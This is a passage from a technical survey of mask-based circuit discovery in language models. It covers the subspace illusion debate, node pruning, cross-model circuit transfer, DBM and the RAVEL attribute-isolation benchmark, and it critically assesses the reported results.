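Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see no reason why a model's activations would not vary along dimensions that the next matrix maps to zero. A legitimate direction can therefore lie partly in those dimensions, and it may still be legitimate even if removing that part weakens its effect.

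Wu and colleagues try to show this with the third unit of the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The part of this unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They argue that patching from 5 into 1 along this part gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject the unit.

But the patching formula requires scaling the vector to length 1, which their calculation doesn't do. With the scaling, the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the test does not reject the unit. According to a footnote in the reply, scaling would make the discrepancy larger, but it removes it. However, the test doesn't reject the illusory direction either, because the network has a single output and any direction that affects it has the same readable part. The example is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

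The general point about geometry is still valid, and Makelov and colleagues partly concede it. They note that rotating the tiny network's hidden units can make the illusory direction the faithful one. They argue that this interpretation is less plausible in the language model, because the rotation would have to combine activations from different parts, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 evidence. Wu and colleagues consider a flip rate of 4.2% a failure to find any structure. They warn that the fall in logit difference can mislead, because moving the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a fall of about 50%. That objection to the metric is fair, but GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a fall of 46.7% would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1. As Makelov and colleagues point out,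 a few parts with effects of this size could together flip the answer.

Their other criticism is stronger. In an experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Many directions could be trained to produce one particular answer, so success on that pair is weak evidence of how the model stores facts.

The two groups agree on where GPT-2 stores the name order. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found a flip rate of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. The trained MLP direction does not show that the MLP normally carries this information.

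### What the illusion means for masks

Bhaskar and colleagues cite this work when they acknowledge that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the model's computation. The risk is somewhat different for masks over a single matrix's singular directions. The input directions with nonzero singular values span exactly the dimensions that the matrix reads. The mask's axes are fixed to these directions, so unlike DAS, it cannot combine a direction the matrix reads with one it doesn't.

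Makelov and colleagues also describe the illusion as a patch changing only one of two directions whose effects normally cancel. Suppose that, from the corrupted run to the clean run, one direction of an MLP raises the right answer's logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3, so the MLP as a whole makes no difference. If the rest of the circuit falls short of the full model's logit by 3, training can open the mask for the first direction and leave it closed for the second. The mask would then match the full model's output by using an effect that the intact MLP does not have. Patching the whole MLP in the full model, as Makelov and colleagues did, would help expose this.

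### Do QK directions match features?

A mask value is easier to interpret if its direction corresponds to a feature the model uses. In their artificial model, Franco and colleagues found a close match for QK matrices, and they also derived what a head learns when its features are unevenly spread. If the head should respond to a query feature $x_1$, its singular direction is proportional to

$$\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1, \qquad \Sigma_X = XX^{\top}$$

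where the columns of X are all the query features. This correction reduces interference from correlated features. For example, let the only features be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and let the head look for the first. The formula gives the direction (0.8, −0.6), which ignores the second feature completely but has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with the first. A mask could select the right function here even though its direction would be an inexact picture of the feature.

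For real models, Franco and colleagues subtracted the average score of the competing tokens from the attended token's score and split the difference by singular direction. This accounts for the softmax, which depends only on differences between scores. In GPT-2, over 128 IOI prompts, a few directions were usually enough to account for a head's attention, as in Pythia, though some heads needed more. They also caution that some singular directions may reflect a general direction that many activations share.

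Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, automatically tested whether short descriptions can capture what QK directions respond to. Their method, ACC++, splits a head's input into signals, each the output of one earlier part of the model along one singular direction. It removes the most influential signals until the attention weight falls below a threshold. Like Ahmad and colleagues' QK mask, it deletes values instead of swapping in corrupted ones, so it can detect features that two similar prompts would share. Most of the causal subspaces it found used only one singular direction.

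A language model then wrote a short description of each signal from examples that strongly activated it, and a judge model tested whether the description fitted those examples better than random ones. On 100 IOI prompts, 63% of the signals passed in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Passing only means that a description beats chance. The lower rate for Gemma suggests that results from GPT-2 small may not carry over to larger models.

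A direction with a clear description may still respond more to a prompt's wording than to the task. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, checked for this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using some prompts that shared an answer but required different computations and others that shared a format. Some dominant singular directions shifted with these surface features, and Quirke flagged them. The directions came from the heads' activations rather than their QK weights, so this is indirect evidence about QK masks, but one could run the same check on any direction a mask keeps.

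Quirke also tested whether head activations transfer a computation from one prompt to another. In Qwen2.5-7B, he moved one head's activation from a prompt about adding times to a target prompt about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the first prompt's answer by 1.209, but an activation from a prompt with the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338. The patch's effect was clear but not specific to addition, so it doesn't show that the head carries the instruction to add.

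## Masks over nodes, from whole layers down to single neurons

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, mask individual neurons as well as heads and whole layers. This is a simpler way to divide up a head or an MLP than using singular directions. Like Edge Pruning, their method mixes clean and corrupted activations, but it needs much less memory. They also argue that a mask trained by replacing activations with zeros may assemble a circuit that the model doesn't normally use.

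### Masks inside masks

Each attention layer and each MLP has a single mask value for the whole layer. Within an attention layer, each head has its own value, and so does each of the 64 numbers the head computes. Within an MLP, each hidden neuron and each output neuron has its own value. The output neurons are the 768 numbers the MLP adds to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 55,465 mask values in total.

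The model processes the two prompts in parallel streams. The corrupted stream runs normally and supplies the replacement values. In the other stream, each node passes on a mixture of its current and corrupted activations, weighted by the same hard-concrete masks as in Edge Pruning.

After training, a node stays in the circuit if its mask was more likely than not to be above 0. A node whose mask was typically only 0.1 therefore becomes fully clean, so the final circuit can behave differently from the one training optimised. If a layer or head has a final mask of 0, the method also removes everything inside it. This doesn't change the output, since an MLP with a mask of 0 passes on its corrupted value whatever its neurons do, but it avoids counting neurons that have no effect as part of the circuit.

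### Why node masks need less memory

Node masks save memory because they avoid Edge Pruning's disentangled residual stream. Having fewer masks saves little, since GPT-2 small has only about 32,000 edges. With node masks, every later part of the model receives the same mixture of clean and corrupted activations from a given node, so the ordinary running sum is enough, with a second one for the corrupted prompt. Training still stores activations for the backward pass, but it doesn't need a separate mixture for each receiver.

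In Haider and colleagues' comparison, node masks used 6.3 GB of memory and took just under six minutes, while Edge Pruning used 33.4 GB and took 46 minutes. DiscoGP, from *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024) by Yu, Niu and colleagues, used 17.6 GB and took 49 minutes. It trains masks with zeros instead of corrupted values. EAP finished in 21 seconds but used 72.8 GB, mainly because it loaded the whole dataset as a single batch.

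Extending edge masks to neurons would be impractical because 55,000 nodes can have more than a billion connections. Masking nodes instead identifies the parts of a circuit but not which of them exchange information, as Haider and colleagues acknowledge.

### The three-part loss

The training loss combines imitation of the model, success on the task and sparsity:

$$(1-\lambda)\big[\mathrm{KL} + \max(0,\;\mu - (\ell_{\text{right}} - \ell_{\text{wrong}}))\big] + \lambda\,S$$

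Here $\ell_{\text{right}}$ and $\ell_{\text{wrong}}$ are the circuit's logits for the two answers, μ is a fixed margin, and S measures how many masks are likely to stay open. With a margin of 2, for example, a circuit that favours the right answer by 1.5 logits has a margin loss of 0.5, and one that favours it by 2 or more has a margin loss of 0.

The margin term conflicts with the KL term if the model itself prefers the right answer by less than the margin.

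Haider and colleagues normalise S separately at each level so that neurons do not outweigh layers simply because there are more of them. If all levels then have equal weight, closing one MLP in GPT-2 small reduces the loss as much as closing 3,072 hidden neurons, which favours circuits that leave out whole layers.

### The argument that zeros create new solutions

Zero and mean ablation take the model outside its normal range, and Haider and colleagues suspect that the surviving circuit may reflect how the remaining parts compensate. In the worst case, training a mask would amount to learning a new solution. They compare this with the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large enough network with random weights already contains a subnetwork that performs a given task well. If choosing parts can make a random network useful, a mask could succeed on a trained network without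 finding anything the network learned in training.

They expect corrupted values to make this harder. If the name in a GP prompt changes from masculine to feminine, every removed part pushes the model towards "she". To answer "he", the circuit has to overcome that push, so it should consist of parts that distinguish the two answers.

This reasoning requires a pair that flips the answer, but some of the usual pairs only remove the answer. Haider and colleagues' own GT pair, which changes the start year from 1950 to 1901, does not flip the answer either.

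Corrupted values do not exclude new solutions either, since subnetwork probing made some progress with them even on Conmy and colleagues' shuffled networks.

Yu and colleagues, by contrast, worry that corrupted values leave too much of the original computation in place. On IOI, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between the clean and corrupted activations on an edge, compared with 0.597 when the replacement came from an unrelated sentence. They conclude that a "removed" edge can still carry much of the information needed for the task, so tests with corrupted values are too lenient.

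The similarity alone does not establish this. The vectors (10, 0.45) and (10, −0.45) also have a similarity of 0.996, but if the second number encodes the answer, they encode opposite answers. The figure does show that a paired circuit relies heavily on activations outside it. It may be unable to do the task on its own, and Yu and colleagues want a circuit that can.

The best evidence for Haider and colleagues' argument comes from Chen and colleagues, who repeatedly ran ACDC on IOI, changing the order of the heads within each layer. With corrupted values, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 29% of all the edges found in any run appeared in every run. With zeros and the same threshold, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and only 4% of all the edges found appeared in every run. The difference in circuit size makes the comparison less direct, but the circuits depended much more on the arbitrary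 order of the heads when the replacement was zero.

### Results on GPT-2 small

The table shows what share of each kind of part the methods removed. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit ranked the right answer above the wrong one.

| Task | Method | Heads | MLPs | Hidden neurons | Output neurons | KL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | EAP | 19.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.447 | 0.000 |
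| IOI | Edge Pruning | 43.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.169 | 0.952 |
| IOI | DiscoGP | 59.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 6.687 | 0.931 |
| IOI | Node masks | 76.4% | 50.0% | 73.6% | 59.9% | 0.466 | 0.958 |
| GP | EAP | 26.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.148 | 0.903 |
| GP | Edge Pruning | 72.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.070 | 0.988 |
| GP | DiscoGP | 13.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.001% | 5.090 | 0.952 |
| GP | Node masks | 77.8% | 75.0% | 91.1% | 86.3% | 0.337 | 0.984 |
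| GT | EAP | 21.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.086 | 0.971 |
| GT | Edge Pruning | 75.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.044 | 0.970 |
| GT | DiscoGP | 70.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 2.812 | 0.615 |
| GT | Node masks | 93.8% | 50.0% | 90.9% | 83.7% | 0.048 | 0.992 |

Node masks removed the most parts on every task, but the zeros for Edge Pruning and EAP are weak evidence about those methods, because neither can remove a neuron and an MLP counts as kept if a single path still runs through it. Haider and colleagues also compared the methods by edges removed, counting every possible connection between surviving nodes as a kept edge. Node masks removed 93.7% of the edges on IOI, the lowest figure of the four methods, and 99.2% on GT, the highest. A second round of training that pruned edges within the node circuit raised the IOI figure to about 97%.

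On IOI, half of the neurons were removed along with their entire MLPs. In the six remaining MLPs, the mask removed 47% of the hidden neurons but only 20% of the output neurons. An output neuron is one coordinate of the vector an MLP writes, and a feature can be spread over many coordinates, which may be why the mask removed so few output neurons.

The IOI circuit also matches the model much less closely than Edge Pruning's circuit does, although it is slightly more accurate. It scores the right name 5.0 logits above the wrong one on average, or odds of about 150 to 1. For Edge Pruning's circuit, the difference is 3.6 logits, close to the 3.5 that Makelov and colleagues measured for the full model on similar prompts. A circuit with a much higher logit difference than the model's is a poorer explanation of the model, although Haider and colleagues list a higher difference as better. The margin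 term may have raised the IOI circuit's difference, and so may the removal of heads that normally lower the right name's score.

A similar doubt arises because the circuit includes no heads from layer 8, although earlier work found that heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name. The heads in layer 7 may be enough, or the mask may have selected a circuit that bypasses the usual route.

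The results on GT are more convincing, with only nine heads left and a KL divergence almost as low as Edge Pruning's. Accuracy is a weak measure here. Haider and colleagues count a prompt as correct if years more than 10 above the start year get more probability than years more than 10 below it. They chose the 10-year gap to stop a circuit from succeeding by always predicting a high number, but one that always predicts 99 would still be correct whenever the start year's last two digits are below 89. The low KL divergence rules out this shortcut.

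Haider and colleagues' circuits for IOI and GT each keep six of the 12 MLPs. The difference is inside the MLPs, where the IOI circuit keeps 26% of the model's hidden neurons and the GT circuit keeps 9%. The equal MLP counts don't fit the paper's conclusion that most MLPs are essential for IOI and unnecessary for GT.

### How to read a KL divergence of 6.687

DiscoGP's IOI circuit chose the right name on 93.1% of prompts, but its KL divergence from the full model was 6.687. This means that, on geometric average, the circuit gave the tokens the full model predicted only about 1/800 of their usual probability. Accuracy can still be high because it compares only the two names. This looks like the new solution that Haider and colleagues warn about. However, they caution that DiscoGP is not directly comparable with the paired methods, and there are two explanations that are more ordinary.

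DiscoGP's training rewards a circuit for giving the full model's preferred answer, not for matching the model's other predictions. Yu and colleagues reject KL divergence over the whole vocabulary because a circuit for one task need not keep the model's other abilities. They reported 100% accuracy on IOI and a KL divergence of 0.02, measured over the possible answers only. The 0.02 and 6.687 figures come from different prompts and different runs, but much of the gap between them is probably due to which tokens each measurement includes.

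The test conditions also differ. DiscoGP sets the parts outside the circuit to zero, so the circuit has to supply everything the prediction needs, including the knowledge that the sentence is in English and that a name should follow. Corrupted activations already supply this to a paired circuit. In the earlier example with Mary and John, even a run that gave the opposite answer had a KL divergence of only 1.76, so a paired circuit with no parts could score much better than DiscoGP's.

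Chen and colleagues show how much the training goal can matter when the replacement stays the same. They trained Edge Pruning on IOI with corrupted values, first with KL divergence and then with a loss for the right answer only. Accuracy rose from 97.0% to 98.7%, but pairing clean and corrupted activations did not make the circuits stable without the KL term. The lowest overlap between any two circuits from different random starts fell from 34% to 6%.

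DiscoGP's high KL divergence is therefore poor evidence for the new-solution argument. A direct test would train the same node masks with the same loss, once with zeros and once with corrupted values, then evaluate both circuits under both conditions. Haider and colleagues did not report such a test.

### Larger models

Because the method uses little memory, Haider and colleagues could apply node masks to Llama 3.1-8B on a single 40 GB GPU. On IOI, the mask removed 91.0% of the heads, 28.1% of the MLPs and 65.1% of the output neurons. On GP, it removed 94.5%, 40.6% and 72.5%. Most of the remaining IOI heads were in the second half of the model, while the remaining MLPs were spread across most of the model, with a gap between layers 22 and 28.

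Haider and colleagues say these circuits stay close to the original model. They ran no other method on Llama because of the compute required, so it is unknown whether Edge Pruning's circuits would match the 8B model more closely, as they do for GPT-2 small.

They examined a smaller model, Llama 3.2-1B, in more detail. Its IOI circuit kept 58 of 512 heads. Some promote the right name and others suppress the repeated one, much as in the manual circuit for GPT-2 small. Five random starts produced very similar circuits, which is reassuring, but all five used the same loss and the same kind of pair, and none penalized overlap the way Chen and colleagues did to find alternatives.

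In GPT-2 XL, the GT circuit kept all 25 heads in four attention layers and none in the other 44, with a KL divergence of only 0.005. Haider and colleagues take this as evidence that the task is highly localised. But keeping every head in a layer doesn't show which of them matter, and the pressure to remove whole layers may partly explain why the remaining heads are concentrated in so few.

### Transferring a circuit to a larger model

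Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, use the same mixture of activations to predict a large model's circuit from a smaller model's. What they train is a matrix W that translates between the two models' nodes:

1. Score every head and MLP in the small model with a version of attribution patching.
2. Multiply these scores by W to get a score for every node in the large model, and turn each score into a mask value with a sigmoid.
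3. Run the large model on the corrupted prompt and mix in clean activations according to the mask.
4. Adjust W to reduce the KL divergence from the clean output, plus a penalty on the average mask value.

To get from the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to the 3-billion one, W needs 528 rows and 700 columns, or about 370,000 trainable numbers.

The clean activations come from an undisturbed clean run, so this is denoising. W can therefore learn to leave out early nodes that matter, as in the "Nobel Peace" example.

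Shao and colleagues used six tasks: IOI, addition, subtraction, a multiple-choice task and two sets of school science questions. They ranked the large model's nodes by predicted score, kept different shares of them, and measured how much of the model's performance each circuit recovered. Their overall score, CPR, is the area under the curve of performance recovered against share of nodes kept. An untrained W scores about 0.25, which is probably the area when a circuit recovers nothing with half the nodes and everything with all of them.

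If W is trained and tested on the same task, it can in principle produce any mask for that task, so success is little evidence of transfer. It is more informative to train W on all the tasks but one and test it on the one left out. The table gives the average CPR in that test and the CPR from scoring the large model's nodes directly.

| Models | Predicted from the small model | Scored directly |
|---|---|---|
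| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2, small to medium | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The method beat direct scoring only for the smallest step in the Llama family. Direct scoring was unusually poor there, with a CPR of 0.25 on subtraction and 0.26 on addition, hardly better than an untrained W. For Qwen and GPT-2, the method's predictions were close to that level or below it.

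Shao and colleagues also report the share of the direct score that their method recovers, without subtracting the 0.25. On the multiple-choice task, this share is 50% for the step from 1B to 8B in Llama and 28% for the step from 0.5B to 1.5B in Qwen. Subtracting the 0.25 lowers the shares to about 34% and 6%.

To check that W uses real information about the small model, they shuffled the small model's scores before applying W. For the step from 1B to 3B, this usually brought the CPR close to 0.25. In other cases, the shuffled scores worked better than the real ones. For the step from 1B to 8B, shuffled scores from one scoring method gave a CPR of 0.56 on IOI, while the best result with real scores was 0.43. W may therefore sometimes learn which nodes in the large model are generally useful, regardless of the small model's circuit.

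The mixture of clean and corrupted activations seems to be a useful training signal. When Shao and colleagues instead trained W to reproduce the large model's directly computed scores, the average CPR on held-out tasks fell from 0.44 to 0.31. Replacing W with a more flexible nonlinear network raised the CPR from 0.38 to 0.50 when the training and test tasks were the same, but lowered it to 0.32 on held-out tasks.

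## Masks trained on several kinds of pair

Most of the masks described so far are trained on one kind of pair per task, such as IOI sentences in which the repeated name changes. If the corrupted prompt changes two things at once, such a mask cannot show which parts of the model carry each one. Some researchers therefore add pairs for which swapping activations should not change the answer, and train a single mask on both kinds.

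### Features that always change together

Suppose the clean prompt is "The keys by the door", which should be followed by "are", and the corrupted prompt is "The key by the door", which should be followed by "is". The prompts differ in grammatical number and in whether the noun ends in "s". Suppose also that one head carries the number, another carries the final "s", and the model uses both to choose the verb. Both heads' outputs differ between the two runs in every such pair, and keeping either output clean favours "are". A mask can find that both heads matter, but a researcher could easily conclude from it that both track number.

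Masking smaller units or adding more pairs of the same kind does not solve this, because every neuron or direction that responds to number or to the final "s" still changes in every pair. Other kinds of pair can separate the two features. "The children" and "The child" differ in number though neither noun ends in "s", while "The children" and "The keys" differ in the final "s" though both need "are". If swapping a head's activation between "The children" and "The keys" affects the verb, the head carries something other than number.

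### Variable binding in LLaMA-13B

Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, applied this idea to an intermediate step in arithmetic. Their prompts assign numbers to x and y and then ask for a result such as x + y. They suspected that some parts of LLaMA-13B copy the value of x to the last token and later parts do the calculation. Changing x also changes the answer, so pairs that differ only in x cannot separate the two steps.

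They therefore wrote down two requirements, or desiderata, for the parts they were looking for. Each requirement comes with a set of triples: an original prompt, an alternate prompt and a target output. When the selected parts receive their activations from the alternate prompt, the model should produce the target. Here is an invented example in which the original prompt sets x = 52 and y = 30 and asks for x + y, which is 82:

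| Kind of pair | Alternate prompt | Required output after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Value dependence | x = 12, y = 30, x + y (42) | 42, the alternate answer |
| Operation invariance | x = 52, y = 30, x − y (22) | 82, the original answer |

A part that writes the final answer passes the first test but fails the second, because patching it replaces 82 with 22. A part that copies x passes both tests. In the second pair it carries 52 in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. An ordinary paired mask misses a part whose activations are equal in both runs, but the second test uses that equality to identify the part.

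The mask mixes each part's two activations as Haider and colleagues' node masks do, with the alternate prompt in place of the corrupted one. But the method selects the parts with a mask value of 0, which receive the alternate activation, whereas in the earlier methods a value of 1 marks the circuit. The loss averages over the triples of each requirement d and adds up the requirements:

$$L = \sum_{d}\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{(o,a,t)\in d}\ell(o,a,t)$$

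The term ℓ depends on the logit difference between the alternate and the original answer. Training raises the alternate answer's logit relative to the original's on value-dependence pairs and lowers it on operation-invariance pairs. A further penalty keeps the number of patched parts small.

Davies and colleagues masked all 1,600 heads and 40 MLPs of the model, but patched only what each part contributes at the last token. They trained on 90 examples with addition and subtraction, tested on another 90, and scored only the first digit of the answer. The table shows how often the model gave the required output, including on multiplication, which was not in the training examples.

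| Training pairs | Value dependence | Operation invariance | Value dependence, multiplication | Operation invariance, addition and multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
| Value dependence only | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
| Both kinds | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

When trained on both kinds of pair, the mask selected nine heads in layers 11 to 19 and the MLP in layer 27. When trained on value-dependence pairs alone, it selected ten MLPs, nine of them in layers 27 to 36. Davies and colleagues think these late MLPs write the computed answer, which fits the MLPs' failure on operation invariance. The multiplication results are the best evidence that the heads copy a value regardless of what the model does with it next.

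The loss is a sum, so a mask can minimize it without satisfying both requirements. Suppose that selecting a late MLP lowers the value-dependence loss by 0.8 and raises the operation-invariance loss by 0.9. The total rises by 0.1, so training leaves the MLP out. Training would select a copying head that lowers the first loss by 0.5 and doesn't affect the second. If the first loss had twice the weight, training would select the MLP too. In the experiment, adding the second kind of pair lowered accuracy on the first by nine points.

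The count of ten parts also depends on the sparsity penalty, which Davies and colleagues set so that the mask had roughly the fewest parts that still did well on both tests. Two requirements also leave other explanations open. If x always comes first in the prompt, a head that copies the first number passes both tests without binding a value to a variable. Pairs that reverse the order of the assignments would show whether the head is only copying the first number, and Davies and colleagues note that one could add further requirements.

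### Preserving one answer, transplanting another

Davies and colleagues say that, unlike ACDC's patches, theirs can be meant to change the model's behaviour as well as preserve it. Differential binary masking (DBM), which goes back to work by De Cao and colleagues in 2020, has the same aim as the value-dependence pairs, which is to find the features that carry the second prompt's answer into the run on the first. Some papers use DBM to mean "desiderata-based masking".

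Let $s_i$ be 1 if the mask selects unit i and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h_i$ and $\tilde{h}_i$ be the unit's activations on the clean and the corrupted prompt. A mask that preserves the clean answer uses

$$h_i \leftarrow s_i h_i + (1-s_i)\tilde{h}_i, \qquad L = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \parallel P_{\text{masked}}) + \lambda\sum_i s_i$$

whereas a mask that transplants the corrupted answer $\tilde{a}$ uses

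$$h_i \leftarrow (1-s_i)h_i + s_i\tilde{h}_i, \qquad L = -\log P_{\text{masked}}(\tilde{a}) + \lambda\sum_i s_i$$

The selected units keep their clean values in the first case, where the target is the clean output, and lose them in the second, where the target is the corrupted answer.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies DBM to the individual numbers of one activation vector. It sets $s_i = \sigma(m_i/T)$, where $m_i$ is trainable and the temperature $T$ falls from 0.01 to 0.0000001 during training. The mask becomes binary as $T$ falls. At $m_i = 0.001$, for example, $s_i$ starts at 0.52 and ends at practically 1. The paper writes the sparsity penalty as λ times the sum of the absolute values of $m_i$. Taken literally, this pulls $m_i$ towards 0 and therefore $s_i$ towards one half, whereas the penalty on $s_i$ in the formula above favours a small selection.

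The reversal changes more than the labels, even though swapping the two prompts turns the second mixture into the first. Transplanting holds the selected units at their stored values and lets the rest of the model respond, whereas in Edge Pruning the model recomputes the values inside the circuit.

Like denoising in the "Nobel Peace" example, a transplanting mask can therefore find a point that the information passes through, but its training does not require it to include the whole route. The ten parts in LLaMA-13B are not a complete circuit for addition in the sense used in earlier sections.

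Operation-invariance pairs test whether the model still gives the original answer when the selected parts are replaced. Edge Pruning also has the original answer as its target, but it replaces everything except the selected parts.

The target can even be an answer that is correct for neither prompt. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for the carried 1 in two-digit addition, which is part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) that researchers use to compare methods of this kind. For example, 28 + 35 is 63 and involves a carry, while 41 + 26 is 67 and does not. If a patch transfers only the carry information from the second sum to the first, the model should answer 53. Transferring a part that holds the finished answer would give 67, so a single pair can distinguish a part that holds the carry from one that holds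 the answer.

In MIB, DBM can select from a vector's individual numbers, its principal components, or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features.

### RAVEL's two tests

RAVEL is a dataset for testing whether a method can separate the attributes of an entity. A city's attributes, for instance, include its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. The dataset also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

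To test a feature that supposedly encodes a city's continent, Huang and colleagues run a model on "Paris is in the continent of" and give the feature the value it has on a prompt about Tokyo. The answer should change to "Asia". They then apply the same patch to "People in Paris speak", where the answer should remain "French". The Tokyo prompt can be as simple as "Tokyo is a large city" and need not match the Paris prompt token by token, because the patch is applied only at the last token of the city's name.

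Write $F_{x'\to x}$ for the model's output on prompt x when feature F has its value from prompt x′. For a feature meant to encode attribute A, with E the first entity and E′ the second, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{Cause} = \Pr\left[F_{x'\to x} = A_{E'}\right], \qquad \mathrm{Iso} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\Pr\left[F_{x'\to x^*} = A^*_{E}\right]$$

where $x^*$ is a prompt that asks for another attribute $A^*$ of the first entity. The overall score is the average of Cause and Iso. A larger feature generally raises Cause and lowers Iso.

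DBM and DAS (the trained-direction method from the subspace illusion debate) originally optimised only for Cause. Huang and colleagues added an Iso loss to each. The table gives the results in Llama2-7B for cities not used in training.

| Method | Training pairs | Cause | Iso |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBM | Cause only | 61.0% | 52.6% |
| DBM | Cause and Iso | 59.9% | 63.8% |
| DAS | Cause only | 73.0% | 51.3% |
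| DAS | Cause and Iso | 57.1% | 89.8% |

The extra pairs improved isolation in both methods, but much more in DAS. This is plausibly because DAS learns its own axes, while a DBM mask can only include or exclude each number in the vector, along with everything else that number encodes. The improvement in DAS came with a 16-point drop in its Cause score. In DBM, the Iso pairs also replaced the sparsity penalty. Huang and colleagues found that training usually went better without the penalty once a mask was trained to leave other attributes unchanged.

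The average of the two scores can be misleadingly high for a patch that does nothing. Such a patch has an Iso score close to the model's own accuracy, which is about 95% on this dataset, and a Cause score near 0 for attributes with many possible values, so its average is almost 50%. For the birth years of laureates not seen in training, DBM found essentially nothing, with an Iso score of 98.6% and a Cause score of 0.3%, but its average was 49.5%. Replacing the whole vector, which certainly transfers information, averaged only about 40% across the dataset.

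Even with the extra pairs, country and language still changed together in all five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried, and so did latitude and longitude. Language and continent could be separated. One explanation is that the model stores the entangled attributes in the same directions. Another, for country and language, is that the model works out a city's language from its country in a later layer. A patch that changes only the country would then also change the language, which counts as a failure under Iso. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

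The scores also depend on the layer. The country feature had a fairly high Cause score from layer 8 on, but its Iso score rose from 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16. Researchers who search too early a layer could therefore conclude that the model cannot separate attributes that it does separate later.

### What mixed pairs cost

Preparing the data takes the most work. For each of the six city attributes, the experimenter needs prompts whose answers the patch should change and prompts about the other five attributes whose answers it should not. The experimenter has to know the right answers, and the model has to give them before patching, since a patch cannot preserve a correct answer that the model never gave. Huang and colleagues started with 6,828 entities and kept 2,800 that Llama2-7B handled well. They also reduced 420 prompt templates to 260. Training is quick by comparison, at about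 35 seconds per 1,000 examples for DBM on one GPU.

The number of training examples can be small if the researcher has a precise hypothesis. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) trained each mask on 80 examples and validated it on another 80. The mask selects singular vectors of the model's activations, not of its weights as in Ahmad and colleagues' method. With P as the projection onto the selected vectors, the patch is

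$$h \leftarrow (I-P)\,h + P\,\tilde{h}$$

so it removes what the clean activation contains in this subspace and inserts what the corrupted one contains. The training target is the output that an explicit causal model of the task predicts for the patch. Each experiment had its own mask, however, so no single mask had to pass all the tests.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) combines more requirements in its loss to find the heads and MLP neurons that hold particular facts for a particular task. Deleting the selected parts should remove the target facts but leave other facts in the same task intact. Patching the activations of those parts into a run on a prompt corrupted with a random placeholder should restore the target facts but no others.

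When two redundant heads feed an OR, deleting only one of them leaves the answer intact. The deletion requirement is that deleting the heads in the mask must destroy the answer, so the mask has to include both.

### What mixed pairs still miss

Extra pairs rule out only the alternatives they distinguish, so someone has to think of an alternative before the data can exclude it. They also don't exclude the subspace illusion, because a patch that works through a dormant direction may still leave the other attributes unchanged.

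A flexible method can meet the requirements in ways that defeat their purpose. *HyperDAS* (2025) uses a second network to decide where to patch, based on the target model's hidden states on both prompts. In training on RAVEL, this network learned to recognise which attribute the first prompt was about and to make no patch if it was not the target attribute. When the target was latitude and the prompt was about Vienna's country, the model answered "Austria" correctly without a patch, so the Iso loss no longer trained the method to separate latitude from country. The solution was to hide the hidden states from the second network, starting at the point where the prompt mentions the attribute. An ordinary mask cannot adapt to the prompt in this way because it makes the same selection every time.

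Nonlinear methods raise a similar problem. In the 2025 shared task, one team extended DAS with nonlinear functions during training and raised the average score for the country attribute in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently expressive nonlinear method can locate almost any variable, even one the model does not have, and they call for further checks that the learned features are the model's own. Testing on new entities helps catch simple memorisation. In Huang and colleagues' data, linear classifiers predicted the latitude of cities seen in training perfectly in new sentences, but were right for only 18% of new cities.

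## Masks trained without corrupted prompts

Several groups have tried to find circuits without corrupted prompts, because someone has to design every kind of pair. Most still train a mask, but replace removed activations with a trained constant, random noise or zero. One method ranks a model's parts by their gradients instead of training a mask.

### The case against pairs

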